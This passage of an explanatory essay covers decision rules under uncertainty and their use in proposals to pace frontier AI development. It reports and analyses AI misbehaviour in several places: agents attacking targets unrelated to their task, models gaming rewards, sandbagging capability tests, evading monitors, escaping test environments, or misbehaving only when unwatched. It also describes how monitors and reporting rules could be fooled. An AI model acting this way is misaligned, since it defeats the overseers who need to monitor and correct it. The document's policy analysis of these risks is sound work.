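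Minimax regret covers both mistakes, a needless delay and a harmful release, whereas the worst-case rule covers only the second. With two options and two estimates, it always gives the same choice as equal weights. With more estimates the two can differ, because regret does not depend on how many people hold each view. Suppose three advisers put the chance of harm at 0.1% and one puts it at 5%, and that the harm would be a loss of 60 and delay a loss of 1. If the company weights the advisers equally, the expected loss from going ahead is about 0.8, so it goes ahead. Under minimax regret it delays, because the largest regret is 2 for going ahead and 0.94 for delaying.

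A stranger weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the harm is again 30, but the company could also sell its safeguard to other firms. If the danger is remote, nobody buys the safeguard and the plan costs 2. If the danger is real, sales reduce the cost to 0.3.

| | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
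| Go ahead | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Sell the safeguard | 1.97 | 0 | 1.97 |

The company rejects the new plan but switches from going ahead to delaying, although nothing about either option has changed. Savage himself later lost faith in such methods, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices".

### The precautionary principle

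The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a sensible warning against waiting for proof, and it would have applied to BSE in 1989, but it does not settle the example, because whether a delay is cost-effective depends on which guess is right.

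Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under these versions, the company delays. The strictest resemble maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Going ahead could lead to a loss of 30 and delaying leads to a loss of 1, so under maximin the company would delay even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Puppe and Schlag (2006) identify this exclusive focus on the worst outcome as a central objection to maximin.

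The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection, that precautions have dangers too. If the new model can find flaws in hospital software, a ten-week delay might leave a hospital open to an attack that the model could have prevented. Releasing the model and delaying it then both threaten serious harm, so a strong precautionary principle rules out both. Precautionary classification mostly avoids this problem, because the company usually still releases the model.

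### When the rules agree

If the harm caused a loss of 200 instead of 30, the average loss from going ahead would be 0.2 or 10, depending on which guess is right.

| Rule | Harm of 30 | Harm of 200 | Favours delay if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 0.765 against 1: go ahead | 5.1 against 1: delay | about 39 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 1.5 against 1: delay | 10 against 1: delay | 20 |
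| Minimax regret | 0.5 against 0.97: go ahead | 9 against 0.8: delay | about 39 |

In each cell, the first number is for going ahead and the second is for delaying. At 200, all three rules favour delay, so the advisers don't need to agree on a rule, even though their probability estimates still differ by a factor of 50.

Even when the rules agree, the choice may be wrong. If the true probability is 0.1%, the company still pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.2. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. By that standard, going ahead is right only if the harm would cost 20 or less, and delaying only if it would cost 1,000 or more. Between those figures, a reasonable person could defend either choice.

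Expected value suits a company that makes many decisions that each risk a moderate loss, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. The worst-case rule is easier to justify when one mistake would be ruinous, or would fall on people who had no say, since later successes cannot make up for it. Minimax regret may appeal to officials who expect to defend their choice after the outcome is known. Before choosing a rule, decision-makers should check whether they can learn more or find a better option.

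### What a better test is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the expected outcome. If the company could learn which guess was right, it would go ahead at 0.1% and delay at 5%. With equal weights, its average loss would be (0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.515. Without that knowledge the average loss is 0.765, so a perfect test is worth 0.25, or $2.5 million.

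Real tests make mistakes. A test that identified the right guess 80% of the time would be worth about 0.10. A test that was right only 60% of the time would provide some evidence but be worth nothing, because even an alarming result would raise the average probability only from 2.55% to 3.04%. That is still below the break-even point, so the company would go ahead whatever the result. In this example, a test has to be right about two-thirds of the time before it can change the decision.

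Information can also be valuable when the rules agree. With a harm of 200, a perfect test is worth 0.4, because half the time it would save the company a needless delay. The test's value peaks at about 0.48, when the harm is around 39 and going ahead looks as good as delaying. It falls to zero if the harm is below 20 or above 1,000, because both guesses then lead to the same choice.

Whether to wait for a test depends on what the company does in the meantime. Each week of delay counts as a loss of 0.1. If work on the safeguard stops during testing, the company should wait at most two and a half weeks for a perfect test when the harm would be a loss of 30, and about one week for the 80% test. If the work continues, the waiting time counts towards the ten weeks, so testing adds no delay if the result is bad. The company should then wait up to five weeks for a perfect test. Anthropic's early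 start on its ASL-3 protections gave it a similar advantage in 2025.

When the harm would cost 200, the company will delay anyway. Testing during the delay then adds only the price of the test, and a good result can end the delay early.

### Irreversibility and option value

Some choices prevent a decision-maker from using what they learn later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but once it publishes the weights, other people can keep copies for good. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it for land development. Development can destroy a wilderness permanently, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later.

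Suppose the company first offers its model to a small group for a month, which exposes it to a tenth of the total risk, and learns by the end of the month which guess is right. If 0.1% is right, it releases the model to everyone, for an average loss of 0.03. If 5% is right, it withdraws the model and finishes the safeguard, for an average loss of 0.15 + 1 = 1.15. With the two guesses weighted equally, the average loss is 0.59, compared with 0.765 for an irreversible release, so being able to withdraw the model reduces the average loss by about 0.18. With a harm of 200, the average loss from the staged release is 1.1, slightly more than from an immediate delay but far less than the 5.1 from an irreversible release.

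The calculation leaves out the income the company loses by starting small, and it assumes that the company learns a lot in a month. The company would learn almost nothing from a month without the harm, because such a month is at least 99.5% likely under either guess. To learn which guess is right, it would have to look for warning signs that are more common than the harm, such as failed attempts at misuse.

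A government that waits may lose options too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns of the risks of delay. For example, if officials wait for experts to agree before restricting a kind of model, people may have downloaded it by then.

### Robust decision making

The calculations so far start from a fixed list of options and two guesses. Robust decision making (RDM), which the American research organisation RAND developed around 2000, starts with a plan instead. Analysts test the plan on a computer under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, looking for the conditions that make it fail. They then change the plan and test it again. Their goal is a robust plan, which a definition quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad describes as one "with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures".

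*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND used the method for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan up to 2030 did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and how well the agency would carry it out. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Statistical analysis traced the high costs to three conditions occurring together: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

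RAND then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between supply and demand had passed a preset limit, the agency would take corrective action. This change alone cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency adopted the checks together with some early investment in recycling and stored water, which cut the number to 25. It had to decide what to watch for and how to respond, but it didn't have to decide which climate forecast was right.

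We can try the same method on the AI example with nine cases, in which the probability is 0.1%, 1% or 5% and the loss from the harm is 10, 30 or 200. Suppose the company will tolerate a regret of up to 0.5.

| Plan | Cases with tolerable regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Delay | 4 of 9 | 0.99 |
| Staged release | 8 of 9 | 1 |

Going ahead fails only when the harm costs 200 and the probability is at least 1%, so the company could start by studying how large the harm might be. The staged release is tolerable in almost every case, and where it fails, its regret is a ninth of that for going ahead. This again assumes the company learns enough during the first month.

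Counting the cases in which an option does well can reintroduce the missing probabilities, because the count matters only if the cases deserve similar weight. If going ahead does well in seven cases out of nine, an analyst could make it look better by adding more cases with small harms. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a version of this objection, though they think RDM's defenders may be able to answer it. They also note that there is no long-run evidence that the method leads to better decisions, because the plans it informs take decades to play out.

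Robust decision making does help people notice when a conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption. When the US Congress was debating in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. But they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions. According to Lempert and colleagues, the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it. This is RAND's own account of its success, but its point about the assumption is valid regardless of the source.

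*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using robust decision making (RDM) to choose AI policies that would do well in almost all of thousands of simulated scenarios. Water planners who use RDM can check their models of rainfall and demand against past data. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and the systems themselves will behave, so the simulated scenarios could all contain the same mistake.

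### The optimizer's curse

All these rules take the estimates as given, but choosing the option with the best estimate can make that estimate too optimistic. Suppose a company has three versions of a model that all misbehave in 5% of cases. It tests each version 100 times and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. Chance will make some measured rates lower than 5% and others higher, and the lowest of the three will average about 3.2%. On average, the company will therefore expect a rate of about 3.2% when the true rate is 5%, even though each test was unbiased.

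Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated how far, on average, the true value of the chosen option falls short of its estimate when a decision-maker picks the best-looking of three. Their first figures understated the effect, so the results below come from their published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The gaps and the shortfall are in standard deviations of the estimates' random error.

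| Gap between the options' true values | Average shortfall | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are nearly equal, because errors in the estimates then determine which one looks best. It also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that with 30 equal options, the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by about two standard deviations on average.

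The AI leaderboard Chatbot Arena provides a real example. People there compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. The site let some companies test versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If those versions had been equally good and their scores as noisy as in the experiment, picking the highest would have added about 20 points by luck. Meta's versions probably differed in quality, so some of any gain would have been real. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute.

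A decision-maker can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving the noisiest ones furthest. Suppose similar models misbehave in 5% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between models. The estimate for a version that scores 3% in 100 trials should rise to about 4.7%, because most of its apparent advantage is probably luck. A version that scores 4% in 10,000 trials stays at about 4%, so it is the better choice despite its worse score. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen version again and use only the new result, since luck in the first test doesn't carry over.

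The curse also affects a company with only one model. If it releases a model whenever the estimated risk is below the break-even point, models whose risk it has underestimated are more likely to pass. On average, the models it releases will be riskier than it estimated.

### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse comes from random error. A proxy can also get worse because people start to act on it, an effect called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

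*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players, so the team will be worse than its height suggests. In the extremal kind, the usual link between the measure and the goal breaks down at very high values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The causal kind occurs when someone raises the measure without affecting what it stands for, for example by giving players thicker soles. In the adversarial kind, people exploit the measure for their own ends, for instance by lying about how tall they are.

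Companies can raise AI scores in similar ways. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited, so the higher score mostly reflected practice at one kind of question.

How much harm this does depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model,

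*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the measured score, *G* is the true quality and *ξ* is the error. If quality and error both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution and vary equally, half of any extra score reflects real quality. Choosing a higher score then still helps, though less than it seems to.

The result can change if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality. Suppose true quality varies by only a few points, but a fault in the scoring program adds 1,000 points to one score in 10,000. The highest-scoring of 100 models is then almost certainly a good one. Among 100,000 models, about ten will get the extra points and take the top places, so the winner is likely to be only average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this kind of result "strong Goodhart", because past a certain point, stronger selection makes the outcome worse.

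This is a particular concern in AI training, which in effect searches a huge number of possible behaviours for those that score well. Training is much more likely to find a rare fault in a scoring program than a person comparing three finished models would be. If developers used a safety score as a training target, a model could learn to exploit the score instead of becoming safer.

A proxy can remain useful despite Goodhart's law, and a legal limit based on a score could work even if companies had a reason to game it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the pressures it will face once it guides decisions, since a correlation found beforehand may not last. A company could do this by keeping one safety test out of both training and the choice between versions. If scores improve on the other tests but not on that one, the company has probably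 learned to pass the other tests without making the model safer.

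## Could governments control the pace of AI with a capability or risk number?

A legal limit on the speed of AI development would put pressure on whatever proxy it used, because companies could gain billions of dollars by staying just inside the limit. Still, in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable models, and automated development means using AI to build its own successors.

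Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three measures short of a halt: that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide.

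Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the outlook for American legislation could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

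### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, responded to the employees' letter with *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for the US government. Each option uses a different proxy for the danger.

| Option | What auditors would measure | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: all computing power goes to serving customers | The share of computing power that serves customers | Stockpile training data for later |
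| Required shares: for example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | The same share, the share spent on safety, and capability scores | Have a customer produce training data and send it back, or train a model to do badly on capability tests |
| Limit on research models: only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | A model's age and what people use it for | Describe AI research as exempt work |
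| Risk ceiling: for example, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month | Estimates by outside assessors | Pressure the assessors or persuade them that the risk is low |

A pause needs the least measurement, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Requiring companies to devote a set share of their research to safety would let some research continue, but a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be funding work its competitors could use. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid leaking them, which would make that research less relevant to their real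 models.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, examine whether auditors could verify such shares. They argue that basic accounting, in which each company logs what its chips are doing, would be too unreliable once companies had a strong reason to cheat. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, the error matters more when the limit is stricter. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing cuts the share for capability research from 66% to 20%. A company that cheated might reach 26%, still far below 66%. But the AI Futures Project's suggested shares leave only 5% for capability research, so a company that cheated might reach 11%, more than double its allowance.

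A limit on research models slows development most when each new model is much better than the last. It would also give researchers time to find out whether a new model sabotages their work before they let it help build its successor. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with a similar limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

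These waits differ greatly in strength. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, then a nine-month-old model has about 18% of the newest model's time horizon. The figure is 57% after 90 days, 68% after 60 days and 91% after 14 days. The comparison is rough because models improve in jumps, but a two-week wait would hardly weaken the models researchers use. It would mainly give them time to look for problems.

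Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the public can't check the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what as exempt safety work. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's announcement that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, since nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also told investors about a delay, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

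### A limit on pretraining loss

Governments or companies could also limit capability directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word fragment before seeing it, the loss over *N* fragments is

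−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have 1.39. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training. A compute threshold misses those gains, whereas loss falls whether a company uses more computing power or uses it more efficiently.

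But loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. In December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
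|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit would thus encourage companies to do more of it. Kaplan considers this a safety problem as well as a loophole, because faulty rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want, a clear case of Goodhart's law.

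Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a wait before new models help to build their successors. Several measures would be harder for a company to game than one. However, someone would have to decide what happens when the results conflict, for example if a model scores below the capability limit but evades its monitors.

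OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would require a scale on which "how much smarter" has a fixed meaning, but capability indices have no natural unit.

### One percent a month

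The AI Futures Project's preferred option is the risk ceiling, if a government could run it well. Purely as an illustration, the project supposes that AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all programming to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. For three leading companies, the project calculates that this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

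To check this, let *r* be the chance that a company causes a takeover in a given month if none has happened yet. With *k* companies, the total risk over *m* months is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*km*).

For three companies at 1% each a month over 17 months, this is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%, so the example is right for a period of about a year and a half. But regulation is meant to lengthen that period. If companies took twice as long and each stayed at the ceiling, the total would be 66%, not much better than the 75% at full speed.

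| Monthly ceiling per company | Total risk after 17 months | Total risk after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

A government that wants to limit the total risk therefore has to lower the monthly ceiling as it slows development, or set a risk budget for the whole period. The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks in any month are independent. If all three would fail in the same month or not at all, the total risk over 17 months at 1% a month would be only 16%.

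The AI Futures Project compares its ceiling of 1% a month with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the project's ceiling is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an aircraft failure would not endanger humanity. The project admits its ceiling is enormously high in this sense, but thinks companies might find even 1% extremely hard to achieve while AI was changing so fast.

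Aviation regulators can also test parts and learn from a vast number of past flights, but nobody can check a limit on the risk of AI takeover against experience. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the monthly risk per company was below 1% would take about 300 company-months without a takeover, which is more than eight years for three companies.

The government would therefore get the number by averaging the judgements of outside assessors. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must slow down. If the company got the most worried assessor replaced by one who said 1%, the average would fall below 0.6%, although nothing about the company had changed.

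Despite this weakness, a risk ceiling would reward some precautions that the other limits do not. A company could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing a misaligned model or by choosing a safer but less efficient design. Neither step would help it comply with a rule about shares of computing power.

### What Anthropic's three measures leave out

Any of these limits would need regular data from inside companies. In September, Anthropic proposed three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and published its own results. The measures cover the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

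To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic rates each kind of work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

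The 26% does not show how much faster research has become, because people may still be doing the slowest tasks. Claude models also helped to produce the ratings, and a model might overrate AI's work. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. These figures show how heavily researchers use the agents, but not what they gain from them, so they are no easier to turn into a pace of research.

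Anthropic measured oversight by counting what its monitors stopped. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform. A monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions. A separate system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, flagged one or two in every 1,000, and sent about 50 serious cases a week to people.

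A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most misconduct. Anthropic could help show which by planting known misconduct and reporting how much the monitor caught. A count of incidents would have the same weakness if a law relied on it. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses a bill that would give companies 72 hours to report an AI system's escape from its test environment. Reports would fall if models stopped trying to escape, but also if they learned to try only when nobody was watching.

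The measure of computing power comes from a single week in July. Infobae reports that safety work took 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI agents used. Some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so a low share does not prove neglect. A company could also raise its share without becoming safer, by wasting computing power on safety work or relabeling other work as safety. The 6% is not directly comparable to the 25% that the AI Futures Project proposes, which is a share of all a company's computing power, including what serves customers.

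All three figures would be more useful tracked over time than as single numbers, provided Anthropic kept its definitions the same. A regulator who saw a jump from 26% to 60% would know that something had changed, even if neither figure was exact. Business Today notes that there is no standard method yet, so a regulator could not use the figures to compare companies.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

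The US government has already slowed a company down without any published number. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

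On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

The public has little evidence for judging the policy. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not release information about the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without that information, companies cannot tell which test result might lead to another withdrawal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company. A government may lift a restriction once safeguards have improved, so the return of Anthropic's models does not by itself show that the withdrawal was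 a false alarm.

The withdrawal supports the AI Futures Project's claim that the US government could slow AI companies with little preparation. But the speed of the government's action doesn't show whether its evidence was good. A leading AI developer proposed a way to improve that evidence in a policy blueprint published the day after the executive order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's plan to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, so that it could evaluate the most capable models and measure how far AI is improving itself.

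### Who should judge?

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting the industry police itself. He does not think Amodei should set the pace, even if his concern is sincere, because Amodei leads a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees, and his November essay asks for a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block unsafe models.

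The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile official could use a risk ceiling to punish a company, because nobody can prove that a judgement about risk was biased. A limit on computing power would apply equally to all leading companies and make corruption easier to notice.

The main alternative is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to admit them, but he says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an uncooperative company would find hard to game.

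Even complete access would not be enough, because an evaluator with a staff pass might read every internal message and still have no reliable test of whether a model would resist human control. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' access leads to useful results.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is the central difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could check their reasoning.

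Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely share privately because of legal and competitive concerns. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than company employees do, could help set standards. And the public could tell careful evaluators from ones too friendly to the companies, which would make it harder for a company under a risk ceiling to pick a lenient evaluator.

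Cotra accepts that some information will have to stay secret. Six weeks after her essay, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up. Companies have less reason to hide evidence about safeguards. A company could publish how often its monitors miss planted misconduct without revealing how it trains its models.

OpenAI faced a similar choice over its pretraining losses and decided to publish them. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors could learn from the figures where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

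### Do imperfect limits beat none?

Some politicians think slowing AI down is not enough. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A regulator would still need a proxy for "too powerful", because it would have to decide which models to ban before anyone lost control of one.

A country that slows down alone also has to consider how soon its rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so they would slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the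 US so closely.

These estimates suggest that the US has room for some delay, but nobody has settled how much of a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US should be before it slowed down, and none had a clear answer. If officials never name a figure, they can always say that the lead is too small, however good the measurements become.

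An international agreement could remove this worry, but it would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, describes a scenario in which the US and China make their computing power visible to each other. If the deal broke down, each could also destroy the other's newest computers, but it would lose its own.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think this is too dangerous, their Chinese counterparts disagree, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to a ban. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are supposed to produce a different result than a contest of power would. It argues that neither country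 would probably give the other so much power over its economy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

Even with better monitoring, inspectors might count every chip correctly and still disagree about whether a new training method was safe. In a later exchange, the critic contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. The warning of dangerous AI would probably come from a panel of experts who disagreed, so one country might destroy the other's computers over a false alarm, or use a doubtful finding as an excuse to attack.

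One of the plan's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The creator argued that even without one, openness about research and a credible deterrent would be much better than the present situation, in which companies and countries race without any agreement.

That is a good argument for limits that a government can correct. If a nine-month wait for research models proved too strict, Congress or a regulator could shorten it, and the loss would be some time and money. It is a weaker argument for a system of mutual destruction, because one mistaken judgement could wreck much of two economies before anyone could correct it.
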